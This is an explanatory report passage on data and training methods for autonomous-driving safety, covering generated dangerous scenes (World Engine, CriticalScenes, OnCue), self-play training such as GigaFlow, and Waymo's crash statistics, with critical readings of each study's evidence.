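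Fault is also often uncertain. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-safety datasets, describes an MM-AU video whose label gives the cause as a motorcyclist riding too fast, although riding the wrong way seems to be the more direct cause. The label also marks the event as ending at frame 140, but the motorcycle keeps moving until frame 186.

Labeling a crash with the wrong cause does little harm to a collision predictor such as BADAS, which only has to learn that a collision is coming. The error matters more if the label is used to decide what the car should have done. A car that was at fault should learn to give way, while one that had priority should learn to expect that others won't. A frontal impact can happen because another driver pulled out in front of the car, although Peng and colleagues describe such impacts as characteristic of crashes in which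 the tested car is at fault.

Like near-crash records, crash records mostly show the mistakes of human drivers, and an automated car will make different ones. If a driver with a dashcam crashed while looking at a phone, a car that always watches the road might have avoided the crash without any special training. The statistics that guide CrashSim come from a 2007 NHTSA report, so they predate the spread of automatic emergency braking. Crash records are still a good source on how other drivers behave, because humans will drive most of the vehicles around an automated car for a long time.

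Finally, the crash videos that people share overrepresent spectacular crashes, because people are more likely to upload one of those than a scrape in a car park. If they post one in ten spectacular crashes and one in a thousand scrapes, the ratio of spectacular crashes to scrapes will be a hundred times higher in the shared videos than in reality. *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024) introduced MM-AU, which combines earlier datasets with videos from sites such as YouTube and Bilibili.

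Nexar's automatic recording avoids this problem, but it may miss dangers that the driver doesn't react to. To protect customers' privacy, Moura and colleagues also left out videos that begin or end within two minutes or 100 metres of the start or end of a trip. This removes many videos of driveways, car parks and residential streets, where drivers reverse and children play.

The public Nexar dataset includes only events with cars or trucks in which the impact was, or would have been, at the front. A version of BADAS trained on it detected noticeably fewer of the dangers involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and far fewer of those involving animals. For version 2.0, Nexar partly corrected this by searching for the missing kinds of events. The share of animal events that the model detected in advance then rose from 66% to 79%.

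## Turning ordinary recordings into dangerous situations: World Engine and CriticalScenes

Ordinary recordings, made with several cameras and often a laser scanner, have detail that most crash records lack, but they contain hardly any dangerous situations. In 2026 several research teams created such situations by rebuilding recordings as three-dimensional scenes and changing the traffic in them. CrashSim had used crash records to guide such changes, but only to test planners, while these teams also trained driving models on the altered scenes.

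### How World Engine builds its practice scenes

World Engine is a post-training method that Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and other institutions. Their paper, *World Engine* (2026), describes four steps:

1. **Find failures.** A model first learns by imitation, then plans a path for every scene in its own training data. A simple simulator moves the car along that path in replayed traffic. If the car hits something or leaves the road, the team keeps the scene.
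2. **Rebuild the scenes.** Gaussian splatting turns each recording into a three-dimensional scene, as in the takeover tests. Vehicles are separate from the background, so the simulator can move or remove them.
3. **Vary the traffic.** A generator trained on recorded traffic produces new movements for the surrounding vehicles.
4. **Practise.** The model drives in these scenes, and reinforcement learning scores the outcome.

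In the third step, the team controls the generator by choosing where vehicles should end up. One strategy moves the destination of every vehicle near the car by up to a metre, which gives a slightly different version of the same encounter. Another gives one of the nearest vehicles a destination within a metre or two of the car's own, so the two are likely to get in each other's way. The generator fills in the movements, and a program discards results in which a vehicle leaves the road or the scene starts with an unavoidable collision.

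The reward in the fourth step resembles the Wisconsin researchers' score for comparing two paths:

C × D × (5P + 5T + 2K) / 12

C is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a stationary object and 0 if it hits a moving road user. D is 1 if every corner of the car stays on the road and 0 otherwise. P measures progress. T is 1 if the predicted time to collision stays above one second, and K is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

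A car that safely stands still scores 7/12, or 0.58, while a perfect drive scores 1. If the formula scores a whole attempt, then by Knox and colleagues' test, driving scores the same as standing still when 42% of attempts end in a collision. That threshold is only slightly stricter than the one for CorrectionPlanner's reward. Training also includes ordinary recordings and penalises the model for departing too far from its original behaviour, so that it keeps its ordinary driving skills.

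### Driving in the scenes, not just seeing them again

The team tested the method on nuPlan, a public dataset of recorded driving. The original model had trained on about 50,000 scenes and failed in 5,340 of them. World Engine produced 31,508 training frames from those failures. The test used 288 other four-second scenes in which models tended to fail. Surrounding vehicles followed simple rules for keeping their distance, and the car succeeded if it neither collided nor left the road.

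| Post-training | Success rate | Progress score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Ordinary recorded scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Difficult recorded scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Simulated replays of difficult scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Driving in difficult scenes, without the traffic generator | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Full World Engine | 88.9% | 47.7 |

The full method reduced failures from about 76 scenes to 32, with no loss of progress. Post-training on the recordings of difficult scenes left the success rate almost unchanged, so neither the reward nor more training on those recordings explains the gain. The model apparently had to drive in those scenes and learn from the results.

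Simulated replays raised the success rate nearly as much, but progress fell by 30%, and much of the gain probably came from driving shorter distances. The traffic generator had a milder version of this effect, raising the success rate by 11 percentage points and lowering the progress score by 9 points.

### Is it worth ten times as much data?

*World Engine* compares this gain with the gain from roughly ten times as much ordinary training data. The paper also mentions a factor of 14, which Li and colleagues use as a headline figure on the project's web page.

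To get these factors, the team trained the model by imitation on between 12,000 and 103,000 scenes and measured its success rate in the 288 difficult scenes. The model trained on 50,000 scenes and then with World Engine did better than the one trained on all 103,000, so World Engine helped more than doubling the data. The larger factors come from extrapolating these results to between 500,000 and 700,000 scenes, five to seven times as many as the team tried.

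The result of such an extension depends heavily on the slope. World Engine raised the success rate by 15.2 points. Matching this gain with ordinary driving takes 8 times as much data if each doubling adds 5 points, 14 times as much if it adds 4, and 34 times as much if it adds 3. If the curve levels off below World Engine's success rate, no amount of ordinary driving is enough. Naumann and colleagues saw the floor in their own curve only as they added larger datasets, which is a reason not to rely on any of these factors.

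The comparison also starts from very little data. At 5.5 seconds each, 50,000 scenes contain at most 76 hours of driving, and ten times as many would contain less than 800 hours. A carmaker that already has tens of thousands of hours can't conclude from it that World Engine would save it from collecting ten times more.

### From 80,000 hours of driving to a 200-kilometre test

Huawei's driving system provides a test at that scale. Its original model had trained on over 80,000 hours of driving from more than 100 Chinese cities. For post-training, the team mixed one million clips from World Engine with five million ordinary ones. The model then drove in simulation on the computer used in production cars, in scenarios of about 20 seconds:

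| Situations | Test cases | Type of event | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles cutting in | 643 | Collisions | 45.5% |
| | | Dangerously short times to collision | 13.4% |
| Rare encounters | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 15.8% |
| | | Collisions at junctions | 24.1% |
| Ordinary driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving road users | 13.2% |
| | | Collisions with stationary objects | 20.0% |

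The headline 45.5% fall in collisions applies only to vehicles cutting in, and the other collision rates fell by between 13% and 24%. The figure is hard to judge without the number of collisions. A fall from 110 collisions to 60 would be 45.5%, and so would a fall from 11 to 6, which could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall result, because all six measures improved. But the original model didn't get the extra training on five million ordinary clips, so World Engine's scenes may not account for all of the improvement.

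Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell much less than collisions with vehicles cutting in. One possible reason is that the traffic generator is less realistic for pedestrians and cyclists, which the team lists as a limitation.

The team also drove an AITO M9, a production car with Huawei's system, for about 200 km in Shanghai, covering a 65 km route twice by day and a 70 km route once at night. The post-trained model needed no takeovers, but the original needed one after it tried to accelerate while another car was merging in front of it.

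By the 3/n rule, driving 200 km without a takeover is consistent with a rate as high as one every 67 km. If World Engine had changed nothing and the true rate was one takeover every 200 km, the car would still have had a 37% chance of completing the test without one. It would take about 141,000 km without a takeover to show that the rate is no higher than one every 47,000 km, the American average that Zhou and colleagues cite.

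### Putting a vehicle on a collision course

World Engine starts from scenes in which the model already fails, so it can't find a kind of danger that the recordings don't contain. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, instead create a danger in scenes where nothing happened. The team, at Delft University of Technology, used city recordings from nuScenes:

1. Rebuild the scene with Gaussian splatting, keeping each vehicle separate.
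2. Choose a point that the recorded car will reach in 5 to 15 seconds.
3. Find a place on the road from which another vehicle could reach the same point from the front or side. Choose a vehicle that the cameras filmed from suitable angles, since the simulator can't reliably show a side that they never saw.
4. Compute a path that the vehicle could physically drive, and time it so that both arrive together. If no such path exists, the vehicle can stand still as an obstacle.
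5. Compute an escape for the car. It either steers around the danger and returns to its route, or brakes in time to keep a safe distance. Reject the scene if there is no escape.
6. Generate the camera images that the car would record during the escape, and repair visible faults with an image-generating network.

For instance, if the recorded car reaches a junction after eight seconds, a van averaging 22.5 km/h has to start 50 metres away to arrive at the same time. The recorded path now leads to a collision, and the model learns to copy the escape path instead. This gives the model an example of how to avoid the crash, which a crash recording lacks.

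However, the escapes start late. Steering begins about 25 metres before the point of conflict and braking about 15 metres before it. At 50 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in 1.1 seconds and would have to brake at 6.4 metres per second squared to stop within that distance. As with near-crash recordings, the model mainly learns to escape at the last moment rather than to slow down earlier.

The method takes less effort than searching for such events on the road. From 53 recorded scenes, the team made 1,060 attempts and found a feasible path for the other vehicle in 979. It selected 259 of these for rendering and accepted 188 after automatic checks and visual inspection. Rebuilding a scene took about an hour, and each additional scenario took about three minutes. Processing averaged just under 20 minutes per accepted scenario.

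### One model learned to escape and another hardly did

Theocharous and colleagues trained two existing end-to-end models, UniAD and SparseDrive, on 100 generated scenarios and 100 real scenes. The generated scenarios contained 3,789 frames, or roughly half an hour of driving at two frames per second. The models then drove in NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop test that puts vehicles in the car's way and uses a different technique to generate the images. Each version drove 2,000 times, 100 times in each of 20 set-ups. These are the collision rates:

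| Model | Oncoming vehicle | Stationary vehicle | Vehicle from the side | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, trained on the scenarios | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, more paths but no training | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, more paths and training | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

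SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half, while UniAD's barely changed. This is the opposite of what the open-loop results suggested. On 20 generated scenarios that the models had not trained on, UniAD's distance from the computed escape path after three seconds fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0, while SparseDrive's rose from 2.0 to 2.4.

Unlike UniAD, SparseDrive plans by choosing and adjusting one of 18 typical paths. Theocharous and colleagues added nine paths taken from the generated escapes, so SparseDrive had swerves to choose from before training began, while UniAD had to learn swerves by changing its existing planner. They suggest this difference as a possible explanation but didn't test it. The extra paths increased collisions until SparseDrive had trained on the scenarios.

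SparseDrive did best after the second pass over the training data and got worse with further training. The team used the version from the second pass and apparently chose it using the same test, so the 28.2% may make the result look slightly better than it is. The team also didn't train a version on only the 100 real scenes, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the generated ones.

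SparseDrive's results on ordinary driving also got worse. On real nuScenes recordings, the distance between its planned path and the human driver's after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and the share of its planned paths that led to a collision within that time rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. UniAD's results on the same recordings hardly changed. The larger distance alone doesn't prove that SparseDrive drives worse, but it does show that training on half an hour of emergencies changed the model's behaviour in ordinary driving.

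### Driving more slowly when nothing is there

NeuroNCAP puts a danger in every run, so a model could score well by braking all the time. A fair test also needs runs on the same roads without the danger. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that emerge from behind other traffic.

OnCue controls both when a hidden road user becomes visible and when it would reach the car. A program then tries up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering. The test counts as "reactive" if one of these combinations avoids a collision after the road user appears, and as "anticipatory" if the car could have avoided the collision only by seeing the road user earlier. The safe manoeuvres also serve as training examples.

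Ma and colleagues used these examples to train LatentDriver, a model that plans from a description of the scene. Half of the training data consisted of safe manoeuvres and half of ordinary recordings. For comparison, they gave another copy the same amount of training on ordinary recordings alone. The table shows collisions with the hidden road user in 484 reactive tests, and the average distance driven in eight seconds with that road user removed, measured in all 644 tests:

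| Version | Collisions | Distance with no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.3% | 103.1 metres |
| Ordinary recordings only | 78.4% | 71.1 metres |
| Ordinary recordings and OnCue | 23.7% | 58.4 metres |

Training on dangerous situations reduced the collision rate by 55 percentage points, but the car drove 12.7 metres (18%) less than it did with the version trained only on ordinary recordings. It drove 43% less than it did with the original model, but most of that loss also occurred after training on ordinary recordings alone, so the OnCue examples can't have caused all of it.

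Slower driving explains only part of the improvement. In about 115 reactive tests, the OnCue version drove at least as far as the version trained on ordinary recordings when the hazard was absent. In those tests, its collision rate was 42.0%, compared with 77.1% for the other version. This reduction is large, but smaller than the reduction across all the tests.

A car can avoid the hidden road user and still drive unsafely. The OnCue version made a fully successful escape in only 37.8% of the reactive tests. In 28.6%, the car was so late that the planned encounter didn't happen or happened differently. The OnCue version also touched other road users in 4.6% of all the tests, compared with 0.4% for the version trained on ordinary recordings alone and 17.5% for the original model.

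The simulator may cause some of those contacts, because replayed traffic can't move out of the way. In a separate comparison of generated vehicles, more than a third of OnCue's vehicles touched other traffic before reaching the car. Excluding tests with such contacts did not reduce the benefit of training.

Some loss of speed may be worth accepting. In the anticipatory tests with pedestrians, a simple rule-based planner collided every time, while a slower version of it collided in 11.6% of them. The slower version also covered 42% less distance when there was no pedestrian. A collision rate doesn't show whether a planner slows down sensibly, such as beside a parked van that could hide a child, or needlessly slows down everywhere.

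### Teaching a model when not to brake

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, dealt with this problem by generating scenes in pairs. They inserted a parked vehicle into a rebuilt nuScenes scene and had a pedestrian step out from behind it in one version but not the other. In both versions, a rule-based expert slowed down before reaching the parked vehicle, then braked if the pedestrian appeared and drove on if not.

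The team trained the model in rounds. After each round, it grouped the scenes by the time to collision when the pedestrian first came into view, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.0 seconds, and measured how often the model's plans led to a collision in each group. It then generated new scenes for each group in proportion to its failure rate. If the failure rates in four groups were 60%, 30%, 20% and 10%, for instance, half of the new scenes would come from the first group.

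Leaving out the scenes without a pedestrian had a dramatic effect on ReCogDrive, one of the models in the study. These are open-loop results, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Collision-free rate | Progress with no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.390 | 0.884 |
| Paired scenes | 0.751 | 0.669 |
| Only scenes with a pedestrian | 0.944 | 0.224 |

Training only on dangerous scenes gave the best collision results, but the model had learned to brake whether or not there was a reason. Pairing the scenes prevented most of the unnecessary braking, though progress still fell by about a quarter.

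With paired scenes, ReCogDrive improved mainly by slowing down before it reached the parked vehicle, as the expert did. It was still poor at braking harder once the pedestrian appeared. The late escapes in CriticalScenes teach almost the opposite, probably because the teams chose to generate different examples.

Copying good examples can also make a model's driving worse. After training on the paired scenes, AutoVLA, another model in the study, had fewer collisions in its planned paths, but its collision rate with pedestrians in closed-loop simulation rose from 35.6% to 74.9%. Two further rounds of training, in which the model itself drove, reduced this rate to 12.3%. Together with UniAD's results, this suggests that a model needs to practice escapes as well as copy examples of them.

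### A pedestrian dummy on a test track

Luo and colleagues then put ReCogDrive in a full-size car, without any further training on real driving. On a closed track, a pedestrian dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. A trial counted as safe if the safety driver didn't have to brake to prevent a collision. The team ran five trials with each version:

| Version | Safe trials | Median speed when the dummy appeared | Safe in simulation |
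|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 5 | 14 km/h | 15.3% |
| Trained on paired scenes | 4 of 5 | 10 km/h | 42.9% |
| Also trained by driving in simulation | 2 of 5 | 16 km/h | 85.9% |

The improvement from one safe trial to four is encouraging because the model learned the behaviour entirely from generated scenes. But with five safe trials out of ten in total, a difference at least this large in favour of the trained version would occur by chance about one time in ten. None of the versions brought the car to a complete stop.

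The version that did best in simulation did not do best on the track. The team suggests that its last stage of training focused too much on the next half-second of the plan, at the expense of the rest. Each version had only five trials, so the reversal could also be chance. Either way, the result is a reason not to choose a model by its simulation score alone.

In trials without a dummy, the version trained on paired scenes had a median minimum speed of 14 km/h, slightly higher than the original model's 13 km/h. This is good evidence that it wasn't too cautious on this track. But trials with and without a dummy should look the same to the model until the dummy appears, so it's unclear why the car was travelling at only 10 km/h when the dummy came out. The difference could be due to chance or some visible sign of the dummy, and more trials would help to settle the question.

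### Generated views of real rare events

A developer may also have a real recording of a rare event that is unsuitable for training because it comes from a single front camera. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, developed a video generator that estimates the car's path from such a recording and produces the missing side and rear views. They used the results to train Alpamayo R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, and compared them with complete recordings from all the cameras. The models drove in AlpaSim, the simulator from NVIDIA's driving challenge:

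| Training | Score (0–1) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen recordings | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| The same, plus rare events with recorded views | 0.764 | 0% |
| The same, plus rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |

Generated views were nearly as useful as recorded ones in this test. But the rare events were real, and so was the front view, which usually shows most of the danger. The test therefore didn't measure whether invented events are as useful as real ones.

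Most of the improvement came from the randomly chosen recordings, before the model had trained on any of the additional rare events. The test was also small: Liu and colleagues describe 53 events, but the percentages are consistent with only about 18, so the last step from 11.1% to zero would be a difference of two collisions. A model that collides in 15% of such events would still have about a 5% chance of avoiding a collision in all 18.

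Adding generated views of rare events from a Waymo dataset left the average score at 0.748 but brought back one collision, at a complex junction. The score improved for cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks, but fell at complex junctions. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the Waymo recordings containing few junctions where people or traffic cones direct the traffic. They also generated side views for Nexar's dashcam videos, which could make many more recordings of real dangers usable for training, but they didn't test whether a model trained on those videos drives more safely.

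## Learning to avoid collisions without human driving data: self-play in simulation

Nearly every method so far has relied on recorded driving, even if only as a source of scenes for researchers to alter. Self-play trains a model without human driving data. Many copies of the model share simulated roads, each with its own destination, and learn from the results of their driving through reinforcement learning. Self-play has already produced programs with superhuman strength at chess and Go. In simulated traffic, the copies crash constantly at first, which provides many accidents to learn from without harming anyone. If a model trained this way also drives safely among people, developers may not need vast recordings of human driving.

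### A billion miles in under ten days

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model trained at Apple in a simulator called GigaFlow. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres (about a billion miles), nearly 180 times the distance in Waymo's 5.6-million-mile dataset. The run took less than ten days on eight graphics processors. At the team's estimate of under $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000.

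GigaFlow is this fast partly because it draws no images. The model instead receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The roads come from eight artificial maps, which the team stretched, skewed and mirrored to make 128 versions.

The reward has these main parts:

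- Reaching a waypoint or the final destination earns one point.
- A collision costs between 0 and 3 points, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed.
- Leaving the road costs between 0 and 3 points.
- Crossing a stop line at a red light costs up to one point.
- Smaller terms cover comfort, lane keeping, forward movement, reversing and time.

GigaFlow draws most of these weights at random for each road user. The model receives the weights of the road user it is driving but not those of the others, so it learns to drive both cautiously and recklessly, and to cope with neighbours whose driving styles are unknown. GigaFlow also makes up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

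Even the most cautious driver loses only four points for a collision at 36 km/h. If waypoints were 100 metres apart, a driver that crashed once every 400 metres would break even by Knox and colleagues' test. The trained model crashes far less often than that, as CorrectionPlanner did.

As the model improved, however, crashes became rarer and orderly driving came to dominate its experience, much as it does in recordings. To correct this, the team used a filter similar to the one Liu and Feng proposed. A second network predicts the future reward, and the filter discards samples in which the chosen action turned out almost exactly as well as predicted. This removed about 80% of the samples and more than doubled the speed of training. In shorter runs without the filter, the model failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

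### The collisions that remained

The team then tested the model, without further training, on scenes from two collections of real driving. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, the model collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for a behaviour cloning model. Replaying the human driver's recorded path led to collisions in 0.61% of scenes, so the test itself probably causes many of the model's remaining collisions.

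On the nuPlan benchmark, GigaFlow scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier method. The improvement came mostly from better progress along the route. For avoiding at-fault collisions, GigaFlow scored 98.4, and the two strongest rivals scored 98.1 and 97.7.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched every collision and worked out its cause:

| | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 1,118 | 44,097 |
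| Collisions | 15 | 187 |
| Scene started in a collision, or sensor data was faulty | 9 | 78 |
| Another road user caused the collision | 6 | 104 |
| The model was at fault and could have avoided it | 0 | 5 |

The team was judging its own model, though it published videos of all the collisions. Even five avoidable collisions are a lot for 98 hours of driving, the total length of the eight-second Waymax scenes. The model caused about one collision every 20 hours, and US drivers have police-reported crashes far less often, although the simulator also counts lighter contacts.

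Some of the excuses are also debatable. In CARLA's artificial towns, 20% of the model's infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to the car. The team considers these a limitation of the benchmark, arguing that a model could avoid them only by overfitting to such scenes. But people do run into the road, and a model trained on the paired scenes in the previous section learned to slow down before a pedestrian appeared.

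The tests also reproduced only part of the recorded human behaviour. The other vehicles started where real vehicles had been, but simple rules controlled their speed. *CaRL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for driving, therefore describes the result as a transfer from one simulator to another.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

In a longer test inside GigaFlow, the model drove an average of 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it touched anything or left the road. That is about six times as far as US drivers travel for each vehicle involved in a police-reported crash.

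The test was easier than the training, and much easier than a real road. Every driver had the same cautious settings, the traffic lights followed a regular cycle, and the vehicles responded exactly as expected. The model made 15 decisions a second instead of about three, and it perceived vehicles as slightly larger than they were, which added a safety margin. Every road user was at least 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so none was the size of a pedestrian or cyclist.

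The cautious settings probably matter a great deal. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) followed GigaFlow's approach to train a model for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. It also gave each simulated driver a random collision penalty. In 49% of collisions, one of the drivers had a penalty in the lowest tenth of the range, although fewer than a fifth of all pairs included such a driver. The other driver's penalty made little difference. Driving carefully therefore gives limited protection against a careless driver, and a test in which everybody is careful leaves out much of the danger on real roads.

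### From simulated boxes to camera images

GigaFlow's model can't drive from camera images. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, extended self-play to models that can. Reinforcement learning with large image-based networks would take too long, so they divided the work into three stages:

1. **Train a teacher.** A small network learns by self-play from descriptions of the scene, as in GigaFlow, for 25 billion steps.
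2. **Train a student on simple images.** A larger network controls all the vehicles in a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws vehicles as boxes, lanes as strips and traffic lights as spheres. In each situation the students get into, the teacher shows what path it would take, and the student learns to copy that path.
3. **Adapt the student to real cameras.** The team pairs real photographs with box drawings of the same scenes. The part of the network that processes images learns to produce the same internal signals from a photograph as from its drawing. The part that plans the path stays fixed.

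The second stage is a form of DAgger in which a program replaces the human expert and every vehicle supplies training examples. In a test with a smaller network, this method needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images to reach the same driving score. The plain drawings also help because Gigapixel produces them about 1,000 times faster than a photorealistic simulator produces its images.

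The student was DrivoR, the model that failed half of the reconstructed scenes in Gao and colleagues' closed-loop test. The researchers trained one version that plans a single path and another that chooses among 64. They tested both in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with reconstructed real scenes, and on NAVSIM-v2, which also scores plans from positions off the human's path. These are the scores out of 100:

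| Test | Paths | Imitation | Imitation with simulated recoveries | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUGSIM | 1 | 20.7 | – | 33.2 |
| HUGSIM | 64 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 38.5 |
| NAVSIM-v2 | 1 | 25.5 | – | 29.5 |
| NAVSIM-v2 | 64 | 48.3 | 54.7 | 50.1 |

Self-play did better than plain imitation in all four comparisons, but the advantage was small for the stronger version. Imitation with simulated recoveries did about as well as self-play on HUGSIM and better on NAVSIM-v2. The benefit of self-play may therefore come largely from practice in recovering from mistakes, which other methods can also provide.

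In HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a collision, the self-play model did worse than the imitation model, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation model drove fast and often outran the attackers, while the self-play model gave way and got stuck. When the self-play model did collide, its average speed was 7 km/h, compared with 19 km/h for the imitation model. Slower collisions do less harm, but these speeds don't show which model collided less often.

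### What improves with scale, and what real data remains

The team also measured how the student improved with more simulated driving. Its score was the percentage of scenes it completed minus the percentages in which it collided or left the road. Beyond 10 million steps, self-play scored higher than both behaviour cloning and a version in which the student controlled only one vehicle. Behaviour cloning stopped improving at around 100 million steps, while self-play kept improving.

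The paper describes these gains as proportional to the amount of training, but that can't continue indefinitely because the score can't exceed 100%. The student also learns by copying a teacher, so more training is unlikely to take it far beyond the teacher's ability. The score combines progress with safety, so it doesn't give a scaling law for collisions alone.

The method still uses a lot of recorded driving, although it copies no human paths. The practice scenes come from 335,000 nuPlan recordings of 20 seconds each, or at most 1,860 hours. The recordings supply the roads, traffic lights, starting positions and the turns each vehicle has to make. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements. The third stage needs real photographs with enough labels to draw the same scene as boxes. A carmaker with only raw video would first have to produce those labels.

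*TerraTransfer* (2026), a similar project, uses only the maps from nuPlan in its self-play stage. A program chooses the starting positions and destinations and adds the pedestrians. This suggests that self-play can work without recorded traffic, although a camera-based model still has to learn what real roads look like.

### When the other drivers are copies

Copies of one model can develop habits that work among themselves but confuse people. In the Tartu tests, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. The vehicles never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line from the model changed the outcome only once. The copies had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority, so they could confuse a human driver on the side road, who would expect the vehicle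 on the main road to go first.

The model also broke rules that the reward did cover, running some red lights by driving through the oncoming lane, where crossing incurred no penalty. It had no specific reward for giving way to pedestrians, and it drove in front of a pedestrian who was already on a crossing in 15% of tests of that situation.

These failures don't refute GigaFlow's results, because the Tartu model had only about a tenth as many parameters and trained on 57 years of driving, compared with GigaFlow's 9,500. Its training also gave no incentive to stop at stop signs, because the map didn't distinguish them from give-way signs. But Sisask and colleagues doubt that a model can learn every traffic rule through scale alone, and they conclude that theirs is not ready for real roads.

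Cusumano-Towner and colleagues address the problem of copies mainly by randomly varying weights, sizes and driving styles, so the model can't rely on others to behave as it does. They also cite a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles human traffic. GigaFlow scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best model trained on human data and 0.72 for recorded human driving. A model in which nobody moved scored 0.50, so 0.62 is weaker evidence of human-like driving than it sounds.

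The variety also has limits. *SHRED* (2026) points out that GigaFlow's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as its cars and choose destinations in the same way. The simulated pedestrians differ from the cars mainly in size, so the model can learn little from them about how real pedestrians behave.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

A small amount of human data may be enough to correct the strangest habits. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a small model to copy 30 minutes of driving. They then trained a second model by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the first. If the copying model gives an action a probability τ(a) and the new model gives it π(a), the penalty is proportional to

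Σ τ(a) × log(τ(a) / π(a))

Suppose the copying model gives braking a 90% probability and driving on 10%. If the new model gives them 80% and 20%, the sum is 0.04. If it gives them 10% and 90%, the sum is 1.76. The new model can therefore improve on the human examples in small ways, but reversing a human habit incurs a large penalty.

The researchers tested the models in nine-second scenes with replayed human traffic. The model trained by pure self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, the one trained by self-play with 30 minutes of human data in 0.7%, and an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving in 1.6%. But with the 30 minutes of human data added to self-play, the car left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. The share of scenes completed without any collision or departure from the road hardly changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%.

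The 30-minute figure also excludes some of the recorded data used, because all the practice scenes took their roads, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings. The test used replayed traffic, so it can't show whether real drivers would find the model easier to predict.

The GigaFlow team suggests combining self-play with recorded driving, and Rowe and colleagues expect the most capable real-world models to use both. Self-play would then reduce, but not eliminate, the human data a developer needs.

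### Evidence from real vehicles

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and say that nobody can make claims about real roads until the model has been transferred to them. GigaFlow adds some noise and shows each vehicle only its 20 nearest neighbours, but it doesn't model a child hidden behind a van or a detector that mistakes a trailer for the sky. The researchers propose adding realistic simulated camera images, which would take much more computing. Gigapixel's boxes don't solve this problem because they leave out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting.

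Road tests of models trained with self-play have begun. *DriveZero* (2026) put one in a small fleet of vehicles and demonstrated it on a crowded city street. The model's training used starting scenes and destinations from recorded drives, but the model did not copy human driving. Training also included errors from the car's own detection software, to prepare the model for imperfect perception. For the road tests, the paper does not report the distance driven or the number of takeovers or collisions, so the tests show that such a model can drive in real traffic but not how safely it does so.

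## Checking the result on the road: crash records of driverless fleets

Waymo's robotaxis have the longest public record of driving with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo's published safety data, they had driven 271.3 million miles this way in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, well above the 200 million miles Kothari reported for December. The record is now long enough to show whether the taxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not yet whether they cause fewer deaths.

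### Waymo's own figures

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. It then estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
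| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance, which is far below 58 even at the upper end.

The count of three could still rise, because Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports. If it can't get a report in time, it marks the case "unknown" and leaves it out of the count. With five more serious-injury crashes, the reduction would still be 86%.

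Earlier releases gave similar results. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over about 170 million miles, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes 94% over 220 million. Each release includes all the driving in the one before, so these results aren't independent confirmations.

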